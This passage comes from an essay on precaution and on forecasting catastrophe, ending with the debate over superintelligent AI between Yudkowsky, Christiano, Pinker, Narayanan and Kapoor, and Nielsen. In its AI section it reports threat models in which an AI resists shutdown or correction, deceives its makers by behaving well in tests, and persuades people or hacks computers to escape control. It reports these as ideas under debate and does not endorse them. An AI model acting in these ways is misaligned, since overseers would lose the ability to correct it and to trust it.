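Until someone does that, it is better to use separate rates for different kinds of prediction. Confident forecasts that hundreds of millions of people will die by a certain date have a terrible record. Suppose, for illustration, that we found twenty and all had failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases. This gives the next forecast a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or about 5%, assuming it is no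 better founded than the others.

Undated warnings of large disasters have done better. Epidemiologists warned for years that another serious pandemic would come, and the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Specific warnings about a substance also seem to come true quite often when they come from scientists who could explain how it does harm and people ignore them. Five per cent would be a reasonable starting probability for another prediction like Ehrlich's, but much too low for one like Henderson's.

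## The case for caution when a loss cannot be undone

A forecaster who gives a disaster a 5% chance expects it won't happen, so calling her a pessimist would be odd. She may still have good reason to spend money on preventing it, especially if people could never recover from it.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The night would be freezing, and they feared, but could not prove, that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and let hot gas escape. NASA's managers objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

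The engineers would have been right to object even if they had thought the launch would probably succeed, because NASA would have lost little by waiting for warmer weather. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the case, argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. Boisjoly and his colleagues had no large statistical trials to rely on, but people who manage risks often have only imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement. They still have to choose, since doing nothing is one of the options.

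The charge of hubris applies to someone who is too sure that a problem will go unsolved. It doesn't directly apply to people who call for caution, since they can do so while being 97% sure that everything will be fine. But it can apply indirectly, because anyone who calls a loss irreversible is claiming that nobody will find a way to undo it, and they may believe this only because they know of no way themselves. Someone who read the first reports of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 might have thought it was permanent, yet the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Human extinction is the loss we can most safely call irreversible, because nobody would be left to look for a remedy.

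### The price of waiting

Suppose a government can approve a new technology now or wait for tests that will show whether it is dangerous. Waiting reduces the benefit by a fifth if the technology is safe, and avoids the loss if it isn't.

| | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 1 | −100 |
| Wait for the tests | 0.8 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, going ahead is worth (1 − p) − 100p on average, and waiting is worth 0.8(1 − p). Waiting is better when p is above 0.2/100.2, or about 0.2%. At p = 3%, going ahead is worth −2.03 and waiting is worth 0.78, so someone who is 97% sure the technology is safe should still wait.

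The result depends mostly on the size of the loss. If the danger would cause a loss of only 1 instead of 100, waiting would be better only when p was above about 17%.

The case for waiting also depends on learning something during the delay. If the tests would catch a real danger only one time in ten, the threshold for waiting rises from 0.2% to about 2%. If they could never catch it, waiting would only postpone the loss and give up a fifth of the benefit. The same is true when a government announces a ten-year delay but funds no research.

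People who wait will usually look foolish afterwards. In this example the tests find nothing 97 times out of 100, and each time a critic can correctly say that the delay wasted a fifth of the benefit. Waiting is still the right policy when all 100 cases are considered together.

### Jonas and the bad prognosis

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English edition 1984) that caution about technology was a moral duty. In *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Dinneen (2014) writes that scholars generally credit the book with laying the foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never used the term.

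Jonas argued that people's actions now have effects reaching much further than they can predict, and that people can now destroy humanity, which no earlier generation could. Because the stakes are so high and the predictions so poor, he proposed as a practical rule "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". The rule rests on his axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He allowed that a statesman might risk his whole nation to prevent something even worse, but not to win it a more glorious future.

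Jonas thought people would have to learn to be afraid. Fear of a violent death comes naturally, and he expected it to be enough, for the most part, to prevent a nuclear war. He worried more about slow catastrophes caused by rising production, consumption and population. Those would mostly harm people who haven't been born yet, and hardly anyone feels fear on their behalf. So he thought people have a duty to imagine such futures in detail and let themselves be moved by them. He called this a "heuristics of fear", partly because he thought people find out what they value by noticing what they would hate to lose.

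Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them when they succeed and the disaster doesn't arrive. This is a good defence of the warnings about CFCs, but not of Ehrlich's.

Jonas derived the duty to preserve humanity from a theory that nature has purposes and that life is therefore good in itself. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks Jonas never showed that the rational metaphysics he needed was possible. But many people with no theory of nature want humanity to continue, and they can accept the duty anyway. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, finds unwarranted pessimism in the opposing view's assumption that the ordinary human condition is so bad that people must improve it at all costs.

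Jonas's rule raises a more serious problem if people use it to decide what to believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a version that gives more weight to evidence of harm than to equally good evidence of safety. The ethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected that this would distort people's beliefs about the world and could do more harm than good in the long run. Some defenders reply that this version suits regulators, whose job is to prevent harm, even if it would be bad for scientists, whose job is to find the truth.

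It seems better to base probabilities on the evidence alone and apply caution when making the decision. Suppose a regulator's evidence supports a 0.1% chance of danger in the waiting example. She should approve the technology, because the table already includes the size of the loss. If she raises the chance to 1% to be on the safe side, she will count the loss twice and wait instead. She will also mislead anyone who uses her estimate for another purpose.

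### Weak and strong precaution

Governments have written caution into many treaties and laws. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and agreed on a more demanding principle, that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

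These are examples of the weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle, which Buchak (2019) distinguishes in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. Under the weak form, uncertainty is not a reason against taking precautions. Under the strong form, it is a reason for taking them, so people must take serious measures to prevent any serious harm they can't rule out.

The weak form of the precautionary principle and the charge of hubris are both objections to mistaking a lack of knowledge for knowledge, so a person could consistently make both. The Rio Declaration was a response to officials who treated "nobody has proved that this is harmful" as if it meant "this is harmless". A government that accepts the weak form can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it can still decide on other grounds that a measure costs too much.

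The strong form requires action, but it is hard to say how much. People disagree about which harms are serious, how much evidence of a threat is enough, and what it would take to prove that something is safe. If the maker of a new pesticide had to rule out every possible harm, nobody could sell one.

### Choosing by the worst case

Decision theorists have a rule for extreme caution called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities, so it is useful when nobody can estimate them.

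As a general rule it is far too timid. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006), maximin is reasonable only in special circumstances. Gardiner borrowed most of his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

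1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be very insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, which costs people a modest sum that they won't miss much and protects them from ruin.

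In the waiting example, maximin always selects waiting, because the worst outcome of waiting is 0 and the worst outcome of going ahead is −100. This would be true even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Gardiner's conditions prevent this result when people have good evidence that the chance is that small, because the first condition then fails and they should use the probability instead.

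The fourth condition excludes fanciful disasters. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that many writers on precaution include a similar requirement, and that Henry Shue, who writes on climate ethics, calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement". But it fits awkwardly with the first condition, because people seem to need some idea of how likely outcomes are to decide which are realistic, and the rule is meant for cases where they have none.

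One approach is to ask whether scientists can describe how the harm would happen. The philosopher David Resnik proposes judging whether a threat is plausible by asking, for example, whether it fits with accepted science and resembles anything that has happened before. In 1974 nobody could have given a reliable probability for the loss of the ozone layer, but Molina and Rowland had described the chemistry that could cause it.

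*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures what people have in mind when they take precautions. It points instead to several practices in navigation, which can't be ranked from weak to strong. For example, a ship's captain who slows down in fog and also posts a lookout isn't obviously applying one rule.

Worst-case rules can also lead to surprising choices when a disaster is already under way. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail to prevent its death. In all three cases, the chemical will harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so under maximin we should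 do nothing.

Another rule, minimax regret, is to minimize the most people could lose by choosing wrongly. If they do nothing and the chemical would have worked, they lose 7. If they add it and it was useless, they lose 5. So under this rule they should add it. Hansson defends maximin as the truly precautionary choice, but many people who love the lake would disagree.

Buchak proposes a compromise in which people give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the good ones. In one simple version with two outcomes, the better outcome's weight is the square of its probability, so a 97% chance of safety counts as 94% and the bad outcome gets the other 6%. In the waiting example, this lowers the threshold for waiting from 0.2% to 0.1%. She thinks individuals can reasonably differ in how cautious they are. But when people choose for others whose attitude to risk they don't know, such as future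 generations, she argues they should assume as much caution as a reasonable person could have.

### Keeping options open

Waiting has a further advantage when only one of the choices is final. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision whether to develop wild land or preserve it. People who preserve a valley can still decide to flood it later, but they can't get the old valley back once they have flooded it.

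Suppose a dam would be worth 20 if built now, or 18 if built in ten years. The valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30 to later generations, so its average value is 15. If the council had to make a final decision today, it should build the dam, because 20 is more than 15. But suppose biologists can find out within ten years what the valley is worth. If it is worth 30, the council keeps the valley, and if it is worth 0, the council builds the dam, which is then worth 18. Waiting is worth 24 on average, so the council should wait.

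If nobody were going to study the valley, the council could get at most 18 by waiting. The extra 6 comes from being able to use what the biologists learn, and economists call it the quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher showed that it exists even for someone with no special dislike of risk, such as the council here, which only compares averages.

Shue uses a similar idea when he warns that gambling on a less ambitious climate policy "might be the last gamble possible". People can try something else after most bad decisions, but a decision that ends civilization or sets off unstoppable changes also takes away the chance to learn from the mistake. This is a problem for anyone who relies on future ingenuity, including Deutsch, because people must be alive and able to do research to find solutions that nobody has thought of yet.

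Precautions can be hard to reverse too. A country that closes an industry may lose the people who know how to run it. And if the council could build the dam only this year, because the money would otherwise go elsewhere, waiting would be worth 15 and it should go ahead.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when scientists calculate a tiny risk, people should not take the number at face value, because the scientists may have made a mistake.

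Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the scientists' argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The chance people care about is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The combined chance is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, the world's population when Ord and colleagues did the calculation, the average number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500.

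One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. A statistical study of medical journals suggested that, if all editors were as careful as those at the top journals, they would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of Castle Bravo left out the lithium-7 reaction. Or somebody may make an arithmetic mistake. Even hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

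Some people worried that a collider in New York State would produce "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the risk at less than two in a billion per year, but their safety argument was flawed. It had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and Tegmark pointed out that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival.

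When Bostrom and Tegmark repaired the argument, however, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year. A safety argument can be flawed even if the activity it defends is perfectly safe. That makes P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, the hardest number to choose. If people learn nothing from a flawed argument, they should return to the probability they assigned before reading it, which for many strange disasters was already very low.

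According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at an Oxford conference spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a figure that low. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, the combined probability is one in a trillion. That is 10²⁸ times the physicist's bound, but still small enough for most people to accept.

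Ord and colleagues were more cautious about this collider. They supposed that society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from running it, and that the safety report had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. They wanted more analysis, though not necessarily a ban. They also praised the report for offering several arguments for safety, all of which would have to fail. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million, though a shared mistake would make it much higher.

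Errors in a calculation could make the true risk lower or higher than estimated, but an estimate of one in a billion can be only slightly too high, while it can be far too low. An extreme pessimist who calculates that disaster is 99.9999% certain should also allow for mistakes, and will end up less certain. For a middling estimate such as 10%, a small chance of error hardly matters.

This argument could also be wrong, as its authors admit. But even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, the best estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

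### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a regulator keeps a new heart drug off the market until its maker proves it is safe. This protects patients from unknown side effects, but some may die of heart disease while they wait. If any unproven threat of serious harm is enough to rule out an option, she is not allowed to approve the drug or to withhold it. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually noticed only one of the two risks.

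In the abstract of *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), Sunstein accepts precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic. He thinks that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely, and that politicians delay precautions that would impose burdens now for benefits in the distant future.

His objection doesn't affect the weak form, which forbids nothing. Gardiner can also reply that maximin applies only when the cautious option has an acceptable worst case, so it never rules out every option. But maximin then offers no guidance when every option could end badly, which is when people most need guidance.

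Shue presents climate policy as a choice between cutting emissions hard, at a bearable cost, and risking the end of civilization. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) want to stop climate change as much as Shue does, but they think people will also have to weigh the risks of the remedies. They argue that nobody yet knows in enough detail what a working energy system without fossil fuels would look like, or how to build one in time. A government that pushes too hard may lose the next election to a party that will do nothing, and polluting factories may move abroad.

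A version of Sunstein's objection can also be raised against the argument about flawed calculations. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so perhaps nobody should ever drop one. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism in either direction, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Serious risks should also be weighed against the risks of not acting, though the two seldom cancel out exactly.

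In the waiting example, waiting was completely safe. Now suppose it carries a chance q of the same loss of 100, perhaps because the technology would have protected people against something else. If the risk from going ahead is 3%, going ahead is worth −2.03 and waiting is worth 0.776(1 − q) − 100q. The two are equal when q is about 2.8%. So someone who wants to wait has to show that waiting is less dangerous than going ahead, not just that going ahead is dangerous.

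### Dangers that nobody foresees

Deutsch makes a deeper objection in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism", a policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He thinks it rests on a hidden optimism, the assumption that carrying on as before is safe, even though ships with old designs sink too. People can take precautions only against dangers they foresee. To survive the others, they need knowledge and wealth, which they will gain more slowly if they hold back innovation.

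Extending the example shows when he is right. Suppose some other danger has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the loss of 100, and the new technology would end that danger at once. If going ahead carries a 3% risk, a five-year delay would be well worth it, but after about 28 years the danger from waiting would cancel the whole advantage of delay. If the other danger had a 1% chance each year, this would happen in less than three years. A short pause to run tests may therefore be wise even if a permanent ban would be a disaster.

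Deutsch's objection is stronger against a general policy of slowing everything down than against delaying one project, because researchers can go on learning elsewhere. The biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria could still study the rest of biology, including vaccines and immunity.

Caution can also protect people against dangers they have not thought of. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was thin. She did not know that it caused birth defects, which harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. But she kept asking for better data, and the drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors abroad made the connection in late 1961.

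Deutsch argues for boldness on the grounds that an innovation can do only finite harm but can do unlimited good, provided that it doesn't destroy the growth of knowledge. Extinction would destroy that growth, so his argument doesn't cover the gambles that worried Jonas. The two men disagree mainly about how many gambles are of that kind.

### What caution about nuclear power cost

Caution about nuclear power probably killed people. Unlike nuclear reactors, coal-fired power stations emit fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. Countries that built fewer reactors than they could have gave up some of that benefit, though high construction costs stopped many projects that the public might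 have accepted.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany immediately shut eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest. Using hourly data from power plants, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that mostly coal and imported electricity replaced them. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the total cost at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths.

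The world has had two very large reactor accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by the end of 2017 would together have had about a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. By this rough calculation, an accident would have had to kill more than a million people to outweigh 1,100 deaths a year and justify the closures. The World Health Organization and other UN bodies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, and even much higher estimates are well below a million.

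After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result, and that this led to at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. The evacuation around Fukushima also contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, many of them elderly people moved out of hospitals and care homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation.

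These estimates leave out the risk that civilian nuclear programmes can help a country build weapons, and a nuclear war could kill far more people than coal does. The comparison also depends on what a country builds instead of nuclear power. A country that turns down a new reactor today may build wind and solar power, in which case the extra pollution kills hardly anyone.

But a reactor accident, terrible as it is, does not end civilization, so the case for doing almost anything to avoid one was never as strong as it is for extinction. And closing Germany's reactors proved hard to undo. When Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, Germany could keep its last three reactors running for a few extra months, but it could not restart the ones it had shut in 2011 because their owners were already dismantling them.

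## Superintelligent AI as the disputed case

Nobody knows how to make sure that a superintelligent AI would do what people want. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Pessimists have been wrong about other unsolved problems, but this one differs in two ways. Companies are competing to build the technology, so researchers would have to find a solution soon. The solution might also have to work the first time, because the first serious failure might kill everyone who could have learned from it.

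The best-known pessimist about alignment is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 points about why he expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental task people can) to kill everyone. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, later wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). It was a New York Times bestseller, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026).

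Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, so he doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble. He would also settle for a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he denies that people are on course to manage even this in time and on the first attempt that matters. Someone could therefore fully accept Deutsch's principle of optimism and still agree with him.

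### Which premises say there is no solution?

The argument has about eight premises, and only some of them are about solutions.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone will build superintelligent AI unless the whole world stops, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. | Sets the deadline |
| 2. Nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal by training it, or how to check which goal it has. | No solution is known |
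| 3. A capable enough AI with the wrong goal would resist correction and could kill everyone. | Describes the danger |
| 4. Some faults will appear only when an AI is already capable enough to be dangerous. | Describes the danger |
| 5. After a failure at that level, nobody gets a second try. | Describes the danger |
| 6. No AI weak enough to be safe could stop other people from building a dangerous one. | No solution exists |
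| 7. Neither of the two basic approaches to alignment will work on the first try. | No solution in time |
| 8. Researchers are not on course to find anything better. | No solution in time |

Premises 2 to 5 rest on how engineers make modern AI. Rather than writing goals into a system, they adjust a vast number of internal settings until its outputs score well, and many different goals could lead to the same good scores. Yudkowsky compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented contraception. Almost any goal also gives an AI a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off. An AI that understood its situation might therefore behave well in every test and wait for a chance to pursue its own goals.

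Premise 2 is a modest claim that doesn't require overconfidence to accept, but premise 6 is bolder. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever first builds a safe and powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else, because a less careful group would otherwise destroy the world months or a few years later. He calls this a "pivotal act". His example, which he doesn't recommend, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

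Yudkowsky says in one place that people have looked for an act like that which an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform, and that they know of none. In another he says that "nothing like that exists". The charge of hubris objects to this step from knowing of no such act to saying that none exists. His reason for taking it is that stopping every AI project on Earth requires a lot of power, so an AI that could do it would not be safe merely because it was weak. That is plausible, but it is far from being a law of physics. For example, it would be hard to rule out that fairly weak AI could help governments monitor a treaty that they can't monitor now.

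Premise 7 concerns two approaches. One is to give an AI the values people would have if they knew more and had thought longer, so that nobody would need to correct it. Yudkowsky thinks those values are far too complicated to teach on a first try. The other is to build an AI that lets people correct it even though its values are imperfect, a property called corrigibility. He thinks corrigibility conflicts with the reasoning that makes an AI capable, and he reports that MIRI tried to find a coherent formula for it and failed.

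The argument depends heavily on premise 8. Yudkowsky thinks that almost everyone in AI safety picks problems on which they can appear to succeed, that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise, and that every existing plan has holes he can point to immediately. So he has at least considered whether other people know something he doesn't. But if hardly anyone has searched properly, the failure to find a solution is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. It supports "researchers won't find one in time" only if the search stays as poor as he thought it was in 2022.

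He also has an answer for people who trust in human ingenuity. Bright young researchers often take on a hard problem full of confidence, and years of failure turn them into cynical old veterans. He argues that anyone who can see this coming should adopt the veteran's view now, because this time the first big failure will leave no one alive to become a veteran. Someone who expects to lose confidence later should already have less of it. But it isn't clear that they should expect this, since veterans can be wrong too, as Newcomb was about flying machines.

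Yudkowsky and Soares claim a superintelligence would defeat people as easily as the best chess programs beat the best human players. The comparison shows how someone could predict the result of a conflict without predicting the moves. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think losing control of superhuman AI is the default outcome and predicting it is an "easy call", even though much else about AI's future is hard to foresee. But we know from a great many games that chess programs beat people, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

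*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not fatalistic, because its title is conditional and it calls on governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. It puts the probability of disaster close to 1 if someone builds it with anything like today's methods, and much lower if nobody does. The book is blunt partly because bluntness might persuade more people. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says that MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and may respond to a clear one, while more moderate campaigners fear that governments and universities would stop listening to them. The reviewer adds that both sides honestly believe what they say and also think it makes better publicity.

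### Learning before the first critical try

Paul Christiano is a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) opens with 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that no current alignment plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. He also expects companies to be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Most people would call that pessimistic, but it is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

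Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to claiming that people can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. Researchers can already study small models that go wrong in similar ways, and they can set standards for understanding how an AI works internally and check whether their understanding meets them.

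Yudkowsky answers with premise 4. An AI that deceives its makers will look fine in the laboratory, and he guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after deception does. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception itself in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the later problems. If they don't solve it, he argues, the later problems hardly matter, because deceptive AI will kill people.

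He also thinks the search so far has been too small to prove much. Society has spent very little effort on alignment, and he doubts that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Suppose MIRI had a 10% chance of finding a formula for corrigibility if one exists. MIRI's failure should then lower a person's credence that one exists only from 50% to about 47%.

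Christiano's most interesting complaint is that Yudkowsky allows generously for unconceived dangers but very little for unconceived solutions. Yudkowsky reasonably assumes that a superintelligence will think of ways to cause harm that nobody can foresee. But when he judges a proposal for making AI safe, he tends to find a fault in one version and dismiss the whole idea. Future researchers will be able to choose the details, so a critic has to ask whether anyone could find a version that works.

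One argument for treating future AIs differently from future researchers is that a superintelligence would be better at finding plans than the researchers trying to contain it. Yudkowsky says that someone in the thirteenth century could look at the correct design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air came out, because they wouldn't know the physics it relies on. People may be similarly ignorant of how their own minds work. Christiano agrees that future AIs differ from future researchers, but he thinks the difference is one of degree and that Yudkowsky overestimates it.

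A commenter on Christiano's post said that he had privately written his own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, and that it overlapped a good deal with Christiano's. He said both lists included the criticism that Yudkowsky confuses "this approach doesn't obviously solve the problem" with "this approach is doomed". This is close to Nielsen's original charge, and the people making it here take the danger seriously.

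Christiano thinks safe AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, without anyone needing to perform a pivotal act, by speeding up alignment research and by showing people convincingly how dangerous unsafe systems are. He expects AI to help greatly with research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky replies that people couldn't check the work of an AI much smarter than they are. Christiano thinks that is probably wrong, because checking a result is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

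A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that the two sides are closer than they seem. Even if AI improves gradually at first, it may then jump to superintelligence. The important question is how hard it is to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. If companies can't or won't stop there, they may have very little time to use such systems for safety.

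### Intelligence, motives and power

Steven Pinker gave a more sweeping reply in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, being good at achieving goals doesn't include a wish to dominate anyone, and we associate the two because natural selection, which is competitive, gave us both. He also thought it made little sense to imagine an AI brilliant enough to take over the world but stupid enough to wreck it by misunderstanding an instruction. He expected engineers to test any such system before putting it in charge of anything.

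This objection works best against an older story, in which a machine follows its orders too literally. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the AI craving power or misunderstanding people. His AI resists people because they might switch it off before it achieves its goal, whatever that goal is. It may also know exactly what its makers wanted and not care, just as people can understand that evolution shaped them to reproduce and still use contraception.

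Pinker is right that natural selection is a poor guide to what engineers will build, and Christiano partly supports him. Christiano thinks animal breeding would be a better comparison, because engineers can shape an AI deliberately. He expects that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the present range of human ability. He is less sure about abilities far beyond that range, which are what the disagreement was originally about.

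The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will be less exceptional than either side assumes. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that it will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to redesign their work around a new technology and regulators are slow to permit it where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power to affect the world. An AI in a laboratory has only the power that people give it, and people will want to see it work reliably at less important tasks before they give it much.

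Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without aligning it perfectly. Banks use audits, limited permissions and alarms so that they don't have to rely on every cashier's honesty, and companies can do something similar with software. An AI that writes persuasive emails usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put many of the defences elsewhere, for example in email filters.

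Pessimists answer that this assumes the AI is honest while it earns people's trust. An AI that wanted more power would have reason to perform well at minor tasks, as some embezzlers do for years. Yudkowsky also doubts that people would keep control of the AI's permissions, because a sufficiently capable system could talk someone into helping it or break into other computers. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as a problem engineers can work on, like other faults.

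The argument that adoption will be slow seems strongest for hospitals, courts and power grids. It is weaker for AI companies, where staff can use a new model to write code or run experiments as soon as it exists, without a regulator's approval. If this speeds up AI research, new capabilities could arrive long before the rest of the economy finds a use for them.

### Nielsen's position

Nielsen accuses some pessimists of hubris, but he also believes that AI could end civilization. These views are compatible because his charge is about people who assume that no solution is possible, and he can reject that assumption while still thinking the problem is large. He repeated the charge in January 2026 at the end of a talk about how serious the danger is, saying that he remains an optimist and that there is "too often hubris in pessimism". In 2023, he said that he had no strong feelings about how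 likely the disaster was, but that the risk was large enough to take very seriously.

Nielsen's main fear differs from Yudkowsky's. He finds it plausible that a superintelligence would escape human control, but he thinks the deeper problem is the power it would give to itself or its user. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult of the 1980s and 1990s that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly all humans. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would have served that aim well. People who find rogue AI far-fetched often conclude that there is nothing to worry about, which Nielsen thinks is a mistake.

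Christiano ranks the two dangers in the opposite order and considers deliberate disempowerment by AI much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive technology. So even if two people agree that the risk is real, solving the problem one fears most might leave the other nearly as worried as before.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can keep powerful AI safe by working only on the AI. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of living things, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The model was then very poor at producing sequences for viruses that infect humans. But the developers released it openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that others could quickly restore the missing ability with further training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent a few hundred dollars further training an openly available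 language model, which made it far more helpful for obtaining dangerous viruses.

He compares this to making matches safe. People made fire less dangerous by changing building materials, installing alarms and setting up fire brigades, rather than by inventing a match that couldn't burn down a house. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Protecting the world against whatever a superintelligence discovers would likewise mean changing the world outside the AI, which is slower and more expensive than changing the AI itself, and companies have less reason to pay for it. He thinks that some kind of surveillance will be necessary, and that nobody yet knows how to design it without giving power to authoritarians.

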